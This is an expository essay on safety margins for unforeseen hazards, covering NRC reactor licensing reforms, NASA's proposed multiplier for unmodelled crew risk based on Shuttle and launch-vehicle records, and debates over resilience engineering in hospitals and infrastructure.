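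The ACRS reviewed the plans in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Draft guidance sorts starting events by frequency. Those expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years get the traditional cautious analysis. Those expected between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000,000 reactor-years get a more realistic analysis, in which the applicant must also show adequate defence in depth. Applicants need not analyse rarer events unless another rule requires it. The thresholds apply to the upper end of the estimated frequency, which gives some protection against overconfidence but none against a starting event missing from the list, because that event has no estimated frequency to compare.

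The committee supports the overhaul in general but is uneasy about two points that concern the layers. One is the claim in the draft guidance that a plant that complies with the older rules "inherently" has enough defence in depth. The committee agrees for large water-cooled reactors, since the rules, including those on total loss of power, grew out of experience with them. It doubts that the same rules are obviously sufficient for reactors with novel coolants, passive safety systems and little operating history. In effect, it doubts that layers chosen for the failures of one technology will cover those of another. It wants applicants with such reactors to make a separate assessment.

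The ACRS also worries about changes that plant owners approve for themselves. Under the proposal, such a change may raise the core damage frequency by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year, and the large early release frequency by less than 5 in 100 million. For defence in depth, the owner must provide "documentation and justification", but the proposal gives little guidance on what would be good enough. The ACRS recommends that NRC inspectors look closely at these judgements in their early audits. It asked for limits on necessity and sufficiency 27 years earlier, and it is still asking how to judge whether defence in depth is sufficient.

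The NRC may drop some requirements that apply regardless of calculated risk. It has proposed letting its aircraft rule expire on 8 January 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. The rule requires applicants to assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the reactor.

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that would limit the committee to reviews required by statute and focus it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule would also end the committee's right to recommend new regulations and get an answer within 90 days. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC also regards off-site emergency preparedness, the last layer of defence, as outside the scope of the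 committee's reviews.

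## NASA's margin for unidentified risks

Regulators who add a layer of defence because a risk analysis may be incomplete rarely estimate how much risk it leaves out. Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett tried to do so for NASA in the mid-2010s. They proposed that the agency estimate the missing risk from the record of earlier rockets and reactors, add it to the calculated risk as a margin, and compare the total with the highest risk it will accept. Unlike a physical defence such as a containment building, the margin protects a crew only if engineers must improve the spacecraft, or managers refuse to launch it, when the total is too high.

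### From calculated risk to total risk

NASA measures the safety of a crewed spacecraft by the probability of losing the crew on one mission, and sets two limits on it. The safety threshold is the highest risk it will tolerate when a spacecraft first flies. The safety goal is a stricter limit for later, when flights have exposed the early faults and engineers have corrected them. Both limits refer to the actual risk, including accidents that nobody has modelled, according to Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*. Since a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves those accidents out, the proposal sets a lower limit for the calculated risk. If analysts expect the missing risk to be *m* times the calculated risk, then

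total risk = calculated risk × (1 + *m*)

and the calculated risk must not exceed the threshold divided by (1 + *m*).

Project managers at NASA hold reserves of money, time and weight. Benjamin and colleagues found that the agency's policies required no such reserve for risk to the crew. They suspected that the optimism behind cost overruns also leads engineers to miss safety risks. The Apollo programme cost about three times its first estimate, and the Space Shuttle 4.6 times. A reserve for crew risk may also be hard to set accurately. Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 34 missions and found that estimates of the cost reserve had not become more accurate in 20 years.

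Dezfuli and colleagues build the margin into a safety case with two claims. The project team claims that the known risks are within the reduced limit, and supports this with tests and a probabilistic risk assessment. The unit above it in NASA's hierarchy claims that the reduction leaves enough room for the other risks. Engineers can control known risks one at a time, but they reduce the rest mainly through broad measures, such as designs that withstand unexpected stress and stay safe after an internal failure. A project that improves these measures can argue for a smaller margin. The scheme therefore combines a hazard-directed argument for the listed risks, generic defences against the others, and a numerical allowance for whatever those defences miss.

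### Running the Shuttle's risk model backwards

The best evidence for the size of the margin comes from the Shuttle. After the Columbia accident, NASA built a full probabilistic risk assessment of it, covering equipment failures, leaks, debris, structural failures and human error. The model drew on lessons from every flight, including both accidents. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin and colleagues (2011) reset the model to the Shuttle's design and procedures at each of a series of milestones and recalculated the chance of losing the crew. For the first flight, in 1981, it was 1 in 12.

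Benjamin and colleagues next estimated the risk that a competent analyst could have calculated without knowing about the accidents. They replaced the model's historical probabilities for catastrophic booster failure (Challenger) and debris strikes during ascent (Columbia) with the much lower present-day ones, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The risk for the first flight fell to 1 in 42. They took the gap between the two results as their estimate of the risk that NASA had underappreciated. The actual risk was about five times the predictable risk just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, and about three times before the 87th.

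| Date of estimate | Method | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Same approach, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar, but without linking the parts of the vehicle | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
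| 2011 | Full model run backwards to the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Mid-2010s | The same, without the lessons of the two accidents | 1 in 42 |

The estimates describe the Shuttle at different stages, so they are not strictly comparable, but the reconstructed risk was at least 80 times the 1982 figure. The 1983 figure was close to the predictable risk, which suggests that analysts could learn most of what was then knowable from failure records. Estimates in the 1990s were too low partly because analysts had left whole systems and phases of flight out of the model. Benjamin and colleagues say that their margins do not correct for such omissions.

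The factor of five is uncertain because it rests on the assumption that an analyst in the early 1980s would have rated the booster and the foam as safe as engineers rated them after the redesigns. An analyst who took the warnings about O-rings seriously would have calculated a higher risk, and the factor would have been smaller. The reconstructed total risk may also be too high. The Shuttle completed its first 24 flights safely. The chance of that would have been about 1 in 8 if the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, but better than even at 1 in 42. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may overstate the risk of the early Shuttle.

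The reconstruction also shows that the risk rose as well as fell. According to the second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014), the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40 per cent, and a stronger nose cap on the boosters then roughly halved it. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank. More foam came off, and the total risk rose by about 80 per cent, until engineers added vent holes. *Shuttle Risk Progression – Focus on Historical Risk Increases* (NASA, 2013) describes this pattern as a series of steps instead of the steady improvement that reliability models usually assume. A margin that shrinks on a fixed schedule would have shrunk while the foam was becoming more dangerous.

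### Early failures of launch vehicles

Two accidents are a small sample, so Benjamin and colleagues also examined rockets, which had failed often. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed, or about 9 per cent. They tabulated 19 launch systems that first flew in those years. Fifteen of these had flown at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches in their first five flights failed to reach orbit, or 28 per cent. The failure rate over all launches of the 19 systems was about 7 per cent, a quarter as high.

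The early excess differed greatly between rockets. Atlas, which the United States developed hurriedly during the Cold War, had ten failures in its first 19 flights. Its initial risk was an estimated three times the known part. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, built under extreme time pressure, the estimate was about ten times. Delta had almost no early excess, because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. In each case engineers fixed faults as they appeared in flight, and the total risk halved after about 40 flights.

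These data show clearly that new rockets fail more often, but the reasons are less clear. Nobody had carried out a PRA for the early rockets, so the authors inferred the known risk from the failure rate that remained after the steep early decline and counted the rest as unknown or underappreciated. Some early failures may instead have come from bad workmanship, or from hazards that the engineers knew well and accepted because they were in a hurry. The authors also warn that other statistical methods give noticeably different initial failure rates for the same rockets.

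The figures from other industries show the same pattern but are rougher. Early aircraft components of one type had failure rates up to 12 times those of mature ones, and some American army systems up to six times. The authors halved both figures, to six and three, to allow for improvements in technology, using the Shuttle as a guide. Two of the three reactor core melts happened within about the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the forecast rate.

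### Choosing the margin

The recommended margin depends on the design, the organisation and the schedule. It is larger when the connections between subsystems are complicated, or when the technology is new or scaled up beyond engineers' experience. It is also larger when managers rank cost above safety, the hierarchy discourages junior staff from speaking up, or oversight of contractors is weak. In 1999 the Mars Climate Orbiter failed because one organisation's software used metric units and another's used imperial ones. Benjamin and colleagues put the most emphasis on pressure to meet an unrealistic schedule. Proven technology, extensive testing and an open management style lower the margin.

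| Margin (*m*) | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk level | Mature Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz |
| about 1 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, familiar technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| about 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure and safety merely equal to cost, or strong time pressure and safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle as it would have been with the improvements made after Columbia |
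| about 4 | New technology, strong time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology far beyond experience | Molniya and Soyuz, first 75 flights |

Suppose NASA sets a risk threshold of 0.008, or 1 in 125, for a new capsule, and the PRA gives 0.005, or 1 in 200. The capsule passes on calculated risk alone. A margin of 1 doubles the total to 0.010, so the capsule fails, and the engineers must bring the calculated risk down to 0.004. If the project has a tight schedule and managers who give cost and safety equal priority, the margin is 4 and the total is 0.025, about three times the threshold. The engineers would then have to reduce the calculated risk to 0.0016, or 1 in 625, or persuade NASA that the organisation had changed enough to deserve a smaller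 margin.

The threshold in this example comes from NASA's handbook, which starts from the Shuttle's known risk of about 0.02 and doubles it to allow for missing risks. The handbook then multiplies by 0.2, because a study had found that a launch abort system, a rocket that pulls the capsule clear of a failing launcher, would save the crew in about four out of five accidents during ascent. That gives a threshold of 0.008. To find the limit on the calculated risk, the handbook divides the threshold by the same factor of two, which gives 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. The margin therefore cancels out, and a larger one would have raised the threshold without changing the limit. A margin affects the limit only if NASA decides what risk it will tolerate before anyone estimates how much is missing.

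The abort system is a generic defence, since it works whatever destroys the launcher, but it covers only the ascent. The handbook puts the share of the Shuttle's known risk that arose in orbit or during re-entry at 23 per cent and treats it as a small correction. But if an abort system prevented four-fifths of the other 77 per cent, 38 per cent of the original total would remain (0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23), nearly twice the 20 per cent in the calculation. The handbook's own figures for accidents in orbit and during re-entry add up to 45 per cent of the total, which would leave more than half the risk.

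### Objections to the multiplier

Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks, so the factor of five measures how badly NASA judged the hazards already on its list and is only indirect evidence about hazards missing from it. A general margin is also a poor remedy for a hazard that has already shown warning signs. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, note that the faults behind both accidents had appeared on earlier flights. They want engineers to write down in advance how a spacecraft should behave in normal operation, and to reopen the safety case after any departure from this, even if the flight ended well. This would have directed attention to the O-rings and the foam, whereas a margin would not have shown engineers where the extra risk was.

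Multiplying the calculated risk also assumes that missing risk rises and falls with known risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this with an example from the Shuttle. After the Columbia accident, astronauts began to inspect the heat-resistant surface in orbit, which helped against damage from both foam and tiny meteoroids. They accept that the assumption fails when engineers fix one narrow problem. Suppose the known and missing risks are both 0.004, and a better valve halves the known risk. Doubling the known risk now gives a total of 0.004, but the missing risk has not changed, so the true total is 0.006. A project team can thus shrink its calculated margin for missing risks by fixing only the hazards on its list.

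The choice of row in the table is another weak point. Under the scheme of Dezfuli and colleagues, the unit above a project decides whether the project has an unhealthy attitude to safety or an unrealistic schedule, but that unit often set the schedule. An outside body such as NASA's safety panel could choose the row with less of a conflict of interest. The choice also leaves a lot of room for judgement. The handbook's example uses a factor of two for a project with moderate time pressure and significantly new technology, although the table's factor for such a project is nearer three.

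A single programme can hardly show that its margin is wrong in time to act on it. If the calculated risk is 0.004 per flight, a margin of 1 implies a total risk of 0.008 and a margin of 4 implies 0.02. Ten safe flights in a row would be likely in either case, with probabilities of 92 and 82 per cent. The programme might end, or a crew might die, before there were enough flights to tell the two margins apart.

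The case for a margin is easier to test against the record of launch systems as a whole. Youngblood and Dezfuli predict that a new launch system will have a very real chance of at least one failure in its first several flights, unless it is unlike those before it. If new rockets stopped failing more often than old ones, the case for a margin would no longer hold. This answers the charge of unfalsifiability better than most generic-defence arguments can. The record supports having some margin for new systems in general, but it is much weaker evidence for whether a particular spacecraft needs a margin of 1 or of 4.

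Youngblood and Dezfuli are cautious about the method that Dezfuli helped develop. They call it "too simplistic" to take a risk estimate at face value and compare it with a threshold. Analysts tend to put less effort into a model once its answer looks good enough, and engineers who remove one fault can introduce another. For these reasons, they consider it "a hope, rather than an insight" that a PRA describes the risk of a mature system after all the surprises are over. They emphasize learning from tests and flights as quickly as possible.

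### Margins in NASA's crewed programmes

NASA published the margins as advice. The 2014 handbook states that its example is meant to illustrate a way of thinking, not to argue for particular values. Dezfuli and colleagues wrote that year that the agency's thresholds did not explicitly address how to account for missing risks. For the Commercial Crew Program, under which private companies fly astronauts to the International Space Station, *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) instead estimates how a rocket's reliability improves with experience. None of these documents requires a crewed programme to add a margin.

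By 2026 NASA had become reluctant to publish even the calculated risk. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the agency had put the chance of losing its Orion capsule at 1 in 125. With a margin of 4, the figure would have been 1 in 25. For Artemis II, the first crewed flight of the capsule and its rocket, John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, declined to give a number. Wattles (2026) reported for CNN, in *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward*, that he doubted anyone understood what such figures meant in reality and pointed out that the rocket had flown only once. His caution about the data is reasonable, but the less data there is, the larger the margin should be. Without a published estimate, outsiders cannot check whether managers included a margin.

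Artemis I also revealed the kind of unexpected problem that margins are supposed to cover. Chunks of Orion's heat shield broke off during re-entry, and a similar shield was already on the Artemis II capsule. *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026) describes how NASA spent over a year finding an explanation and then had an independent team check it. NASA kept the shield and changed the capsule's return path, which some critics considered inadequate. Four astronauts took off on 1 April 2026. At the Shuttle's average rate of improvement, one earlier flight would have cut the total risk by less than 2 per cent. An instrumented flight that exposes a serious fault can reduce the risk by far more, provided engineers understand the fault before the next launch.

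In February 2026, the safety panel that had asked for a "healthy margin" in 2014 judged the plan for Artemis III, then planned as the first crewed Moon landing since 1972, to be high risk. The mission would have combined a new lander, refuelling in space, new spacesuits and the first landing at the lunar south pole. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reports that the panel thought this "stacking of firsts" increased the risk and reduced the margin, and that it warned against letting the schedule override safety work. New technology, untried combinations and time pressure are also the conditions that call for a margin of 2 or more in the table.

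On 27 February NASA changed Artemis III to a test in Earth orbit, due in 2027, with landings to follow in 2028. The agency's inspector general, in a report completed before the change, found gaps in the testing of the landers and in the analysis of how a crew might survive an accident that did not kill them immediately. NASA also has no means of rescuing astronauts stranded in space or on the Moon, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). The missions whose risk is hardest to calculate therefore lack this last layer of defence. In October the panel said that it would formally recommend re-examining the plans for Artemis IV, which is now meant to be the first landing, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

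## Resilience engineering in hospitals and infrastructure

NASA's margin quantifies the risk from hazards that engineers have missed, but it does not help a crew that meets one. Resilience engineers study how people and organisations cope with such hazards. Resilience is the ability of a system to keep working, adapt or recover when disturbed, including by unforeseen events. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited an early collection on the subject in 2006, and hospitals have since adopted many of the field's ideas. Nobody can list every problem that an emergency department might face, yet the staff deal with most of them. An argument that a hospital is safe because it is resilient is therefore a generic-defence argument in which the defence is mainly the staff.

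### Why work usually goes well

Hollnagel uses the name Safety-I for the conventional approach to safety, in which people learn mainly from accidents and try to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong. He contrasts it with Safety-II, in which they learn mainly from ordinary work and try to ensure that as many things as possible go right.

Suppose the nurses on a ward give 10,000 doses of medicine and make one serious error. An investigator who studies only the error won't see why the other doses went well. Many did because a nurse queried an illegible prescription, borrowed a pump from the next ward or noticed that a patient looked worse than the chart suggested. Few of these adjustments appear in the written procedures, which describe the work as managers imagine it. Hollnagel holds that the same kind of adjustment produces both the usual success and the occasional failure. If he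 is right, a stricter rule brought in after the error may also stop nurses from doing what normally keeps patients safe.

This matters when a hazard list is incomplete because a nurse can respond to a patient who seems to be getting worse before anyone knows the cause. But people who improvise can also do harm. The attendant who restarted the swimming pool's pump made a sensible adjustment to a situation nobody had foreseen, and the restart released the gas.

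### Four abilities and a questionnaire

Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities. An emergency department needs to respond to events, for example by clearing beds after a bus crash. It needs to monitor its own condition and its surroundings, so that it notices when waiting times start to rise. It also needs to learn from past events, including those that went well, and to anticipate changes such as the closure of a neighbouring department.

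Hollnagel considers it impossible to measure resilience directly, so he proposed the Resilience Assessment Grid, a set of questions about the four abilities. Staff might have to say, for instance, which events they have a prepared response to and how they know when to stop responding. Chuang, Ou and colleagues (2020), who included Hollnagel, adapted the grid for emergency departments in *Measurement of resilience potential*. They tested and revised the questions, and judged the fifth version acceptable after a field test at a private regional hospital. It has 38 questions on 32 topics and a four-level rating scale, and an interview takes about two hours.

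The study changed only the questionnaire and measured how well its questions worked, not harm to patients. Chuang and colleagues describe the result as a snapshot of a department under specific conditions. They suggest that a hospital could repeat the interview to track its improvement, as a supplement to conventional safety management. They also say that future studies need to overcome potential weaknesses in the method.

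*The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department* (2022) describes how researchers in Denmark used the grid to assess an internal medicine department in a public hospital. They wrote items for that department based on interviews, then refined them with a modified Delphi method, in which a panel of experts rates items over several rounds. Tailored items fit the department better but make its scores harder to compare with those of other departments.

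Answering such questions makes staff think about how they would cope, which may be useful in itself. But the answers are weak evidence of safety, because staff are rating their own organisation and may be as optimistic as the Shuttle's engineers were in 1982.

### How a system stretches or collapses

In 2015 Woods grouped the uses of the word "resilience" under four headings, which Cooper (2020) lists in *The Emperor has no clothes*, a critique of the field. Resilience can mean rebounding from a shock and returning to normal, or being robust. It can also mean being able to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its limits, which Woods calls graceful extensibility, or having a structure that lets a system go on adapting as conditions change.

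The opposite of graceful extensibility is brittleness. A brittle system works well up to its limit and then fails quickly. Woods starts from the premise that every unit has a finite capacity, which surprises will sooner or later exceed. For example, an emergency department can treat 10 patients an hour and normally receives 8. If 16 arrive each hour for three hours, 18 patients are left waiting, and the department needs another nine hours to clear the backlog after arrivals return to normal.

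| What the department does | Patients waiting after three hours | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on at 10 an hour | 18 | The queue shrinks by 2 an hour and clears in nine hours |
| Calls in a second team after one hour, which raises capacity to 15 | 8 | The queue clears in a little over an hour |
| Carries on, but nurses spend so much time checking on 18 waiting patients that capacity falls to 7 | 18 | The queue grows by 1 an hour, although the surge is over |

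The department in the second row adapted and the one in the third row collapsed, though both would have looked the same on an ordinary day. The difference depends on noticing the queue early and having a second team to call.

The second team has to come from elsewhere, such as another ward. If influenza caused the surge, the other wards may be full and some nurses ill at home. A shared cause can therefore disable this defence, just as the flood at Fukushima disabled the generators. Resilience engineers look for spare capacity elsewhere in the organisation, but they still have to ask what could use it all up at once.

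### Threat-agnostic resilience of infrastructure

Power grids, railways and water networks depend less on improvisation and more on their layout. Linkov, Trump and Hynes (2019), in *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, call resilience "threat agnostic". They mean that planners assume some threat will eventually disrupt the system, and prepare it to absorb the shock, recover and adapt, without trying to identify particular threats. The paper assesses resilience with a grid of 16 cells, one for each combination of four phases (prepare, absorb, recover and adapt) and four domains (physical, information, cognitive and social). Assessors give each cell a value for how well the system would perform.

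Linkov and colleagues also explain that preparing for whatever might happen is difficult because changes that make a system more resilient to some stresses can make it more brittle under others. In a flood, for example, mobile pumps that clear the water may discharge it untreated and cause a health problem later.

*Threat-agnostic resilience* (Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a framework for critical infrastructure. It names five properties that should help a system whatever disrupts it, though its abstract lists only four, leaving out redundancy. It also suggests ways to measure each property and mentions weaknesses in the measures.

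| Property | Meaning | One suggested measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Parts can be separated, replaced and recombined | Modularity index, which is high when links are dense within parts and sparse between them | A fixed map of links may miss how parts depend on each other in a crisis |
| Distributedness | Functions are spread over many places | Centrality, the degree to which the system depends on a few points | A good layout does not guarantee that the remaining points can do the work |
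| Redundancy | Spare components and routes exist | Redundancy ratio, the share of components that are spare | Identical spares can fail from one cause |
| Diversity | Components and methods differ | Shannon index, which rises with the number of types and the evenness of the mix | Somebody has to define which differences matter |
| Plasticity | The system can change its structure or behaviour | Adaptability index, based on the range, speed and effectiveness of its responses | It is hard to define objectively, and to validate without simulations or real performance data |

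Planners would apply the framework in four steps. They would identify the system's critical functions, such as generating and transmitting electricity, and decide which of the five properties support each function. They would then choose metrics, including some for environmental impact, and stress-test the system by simulating random failures of its parts and chosen shocks such as floods and heatwaves.

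Trump and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary transport network of settlements, airports and power stations rather than scoring a real system. They also sketch curves of how systems with more of each property would lose and regain performance. In these curves, distributed and redundant systems lose less and recover fastest. They state at the end of the paper that "No data was used for the research described in the article," but they cite earlier work, including a study in which energy systems with diverse sources recovered faster from major disruptions, as well as real failures. In 2015 a fault in a central server halted trains on major routes in northern India, which they take to show the danger of centralised control. In January 2022 a snowstorm stranded thousands of motorists on a motorway in Athens, and they blame the slow recovery on a lack of redundancy in the emergency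 response.

The generators at Fukushima show how hard it is to keep these measures threat-agnostic. The plant had 13 for six reactors, so if each reactor needed one, more than half were spare. Ten used seawater for cooling and three used air. The Shannon index is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of components of type *i*. For 10 and 3 it comes to 0.54, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two types, which looks fairly diverse. Now sort the generators by whether the flood could put them out of use. Twelve fall into one group and one into the other, and the index drops to 0.27. Only somebody who was thinking about floods would have sorted them that way. A simulation that knocked out generators at random would almost never have removed 12 at once.

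Trump and colleagues warn that each property has drawbacks. Diversity can make a system harder to modify, and plasticity can make it more complex and briefly unstable while it rearranges itself. They leave the best mix for each system to further research. The framework is a reasonable list of things to examine, but a high score on it would not yet be evidence that a system could withstand an unlisted hazard.

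### The objection that no result counts against resilience

Suppose a burst pipe closes two wards of a hospital, the staff move the patients safely, and the managers credit the hospital's resilience. A year later a power cut leads to two deaths, and investigators conclude that the hospital had too little resilience. If success is taken to show resilience and failure to show a lack of it, no result can count against the idea, so a regulator can't use it to judge beforehand whether patients will be safe.

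The managers claim that this hospital is resilient and that resilience protects patients. The power cut is evidence against the first claim, but that evidence comes only after the deaths, and it does not count against the second claim. If the only sign of resilience is that things went well, the second claim is true by definition and does not help anyone prevent harm.

An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a regulator thinks a hospital is as likely to be resilient as not, and expects a resilient hospital to cope with 90 per cent of serious disturbances and an ordinary one to cope with 60 per cent. If the hospital copes with one disturbance, the probability that it is resilient rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If it fails, the probability falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Both changes follow from the same two expectations,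 so managers cannot count a success as evidence of resilience unless they also count a failure as evidence against it. If they will not say how often a resilient hospital should cope, the regulator cannot draw either conclusion.

Trump and colleagues' examples of real failures are open to this criticism, because in each case they identified the missing property after the system had failed. To test the framework, somebody would have to measure the five properties in many systems before knowing which would fail, and include the systems that scored badly but coped and those that scored well but failed.

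Safety engineers who use hazard lists can also explain away an accident by concluding that the analysis was poor. But a hazard log contains narrower claims that can be tested before an accident. If the chlorine sensor does not stop the pump during its monthly test, the entry is wrong. A questionnaire like the Resilience Assessment Grid partly answers the objection because it gives a score before an accident. Researchers could check whether departments with high scores harm fewer patients, although the two hospital studies did not.

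### Leveson, Cooper and the replies

Leveson, who edited the early collection with Hollnagel and Woods, became one of the sharpest critics of Safety-II. In *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), she argues that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel says conventional practice assumes that designers can foresee everything that can go wrong. Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked in safety engineering for about 40 years, replies that she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns". She also complains that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking successful methods and then recommends keeping them.

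Nancy Leveson calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it relies on human operators to make up for flaws in the design. In her account, industries with many accidents have often worked this way and then blamed the operators. She agrees that resilience and flexibility are important, but thinks engineers must build them into the whole system. Her alternative, Safety-III, extends the System Safety methods that American aerospace and defence engineers have used since the 1950s. In Safety-III, engineers treat an accident as a failure of control, and examine how equipment, software, managers and regulators keep a process within safe limits.

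*Safe by design* (2020), a post on the software engineering blog Surfing Complexity, summarises how Leveson's view differs from that of many resilience engineers. Leveson holds that a design should contain controls that eliminate or reduce the hazards, so an accident always results from a design error. Many resilience engineers disagree. In the swimming pool case, Leveson's approach would favour the flow switch, and it is hard to argue that an alert attendant would be better. Looking for failures of control may find hazards that a simpler search would miss, but someone still has to recognise the gas as a hazard before fitting the switch.

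Leveson considers only the versions of Safety-II in Hollnagel's two books, but one of her criticisms applies to any version. Nobody can say whether work went right, with respect to safety, without first defining what would count as going wrong. People who study successful work to avoid depending on a list of hazards still need to define the harm they want to prevent. They may not need a full list of causes, though, since a single description such as "a patient got worse and nobody noticed" covers many of them.

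In a paper published online in 2020 and in the August 2022 issue of *Safety Science*, Cooper, a safety consultant, groups Safety-II with two related movements as the "New View". He finds no published, peer-reviewed evidence that any of it reduces accidents or injuries. He cites a review of 472 contributions to resilience engineering that reported none showing an effect on safety performance. Another review, of 46 works on safety management, found that quantitative studies of its usefulness were "entirely missing". Cooper adds that supporters of the New View still use conventional methods, such as briefings before a job and the right to stop unsafe work, so nobody could tell which part had helped.

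Cooper also finds the philosophy circular. As he describes it, resilience engineers let a system operate near its limits, learn from small failures and add controls afterwards. The controls accumulate and make the system rigid and bureaucratic, the problem the movement set out to fix. He calls the movement's claims untested rather than unfalsifiable, and suggests testing them by comparing injury rates in more than 30 companies over several years, before and after they adopt the approach, with those in matched companies that do not.

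Some of Cooper's own evidence is weak. He calls deep-sea fishing skippers an example of pure resilience philosophy, saying that they decide alone and often keep fishing in worsening conditions, and that fatal accidents halve when formal safety structures are in place. But a lone skipper under commercial pressure may have no second team to call and no organised way to learn from other boats, so he may lack much of what Hollnagel and Woods recommend. Cooper is also not a neutral judge, because he recommends behaviour-based safety programmes, an older approach that the new movement criticises.

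Two of the movement's researchers had conceded much of the point about evidence. Andrew Rae and David Provan worked with Woods and Sidney Dekker on *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2019), which presents resilience engineering as a way to transform safety practice. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020), they and two others describe the whole field of safety science as stagnating for lack of empirical progress. They want researchers to study and describe work instead of concentrating on accidents and prescribing changes. Such research would provide better evidence about how people adapt, but it would not satisfy Cooper, who wants to know whether fewer people get hurt.

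Aven (2022) offers a more conciliatory answer in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, arguing that combining risk science with safety science gives a fuller understanding of all three approaches. None of these replies includes the injury data that Cooper asked for.

Defenders can fairly answer that serious harm is rare, so a small study would be unlikely to detect an improvement. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 suffers serious harm and a resilience programme cuts this by a fifth. Researchers would need about 350,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and more if departments differed a lot. A national health service could run a study that large, but a single hospital could not. Meanwhile, researchers can measure a more frequent outcome, such as how quickly a department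 recovers.

### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

"Our emergency department is resilient" is too vague to test. The managers could instead make this claim:

"If an outside examiner disables any one of the services we depend on, at a time we do not know in advance, we will still assess every patient with a life-threatening condition within ten minutes of arrival. The queue will be back to its normal length within three hours of the service's return."

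This version names a function, sets a recovery time and lets an examiner choose the disturbance. The examiner might shut off the patient records, the laboratory or the telephones, with a doctor standing by to end the exercise if a patient is in danger. Software engineers call such deliberate disruption fault injection. If a critically ill patient waits 15 minutes, or the queue takes five hours to clear, the claim is false.

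It matters that the examiner chooses the disturbance, because a department would tend to pick one it had prepared for. Ten successes in ten exercises would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the department copes with at least 74 per cent of the disturbances such an examiner would choose. The figure does not cover disturbances that nobody has thought of, because an examiner cannot choose them. Even so, a regulator can use it to compare departments, and staff can learn from a failure what to fix.

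Hospitals already record much of the data they would need to assess their resilience. *Resilience Engineering in Healthcare* (Kuvrag, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, develops and tests a way to use an emergency department's performance indicators during disruptions as direct evidence of resilience. This evidence can support the claim that a particular department copes, but it can't show that resilience is the reason, because the same indicators would be measuring both the cause and the effect. Testing that explanation requires a separate measure of resilience taken beforehand, such as a questionnaire.

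### Baum's comparison of risk and resilience

Linkov and colleagues prefer resilience to traditional risk management for threats that are very unlikely but potentially catastrophic. Seth Baum had argued four years earlier, in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015), that the two approaches are comparably suited to all four kinds of threat in his title. He takes the risk approach to mean mainly reducing the probability and size of losses, rather than helping a system withstand or recover from a disturbance.

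Baum argues that neither risk analysis nor resilience analysis is possible for a completely unknown threat, but that such threats are rare because people usually have some information. During the Black Death, the Venetians did not know that a bacterium caused the plague, but they knew that something was spreading it, and they quarantined incoming ships. Baum counts quarantine as both risk management and resilience management. He also argues that a rough estimate is usually possible for threats that people call unquantifiable. The Venetians, for example, could see that the plague was killing many people.

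Some risk analysts consider one component at a time or neglect unlikely catastrophes. Baum regards these as mistakes in practice, which resilience analysts also make, rather than faults of either approach. The discovery of the reactor leak that bypasses the containment supports his view, because it shows that risk analysis can deal with systems whose parts affect one another.

Baum's case is weaker where people know how harm would arrive but cannot estimate its probability. A hospital can train a second team for surges without estimating the chance of any particular epidemic, and a risk analyst would struggle to quantify the benefit. But the hospital does know that most disasters reach it as many patients arriving at once. The coverage premise of a generic-defence argument rests on this kind of partial knowledge, so he is right that resilience does not work from total ignorance.

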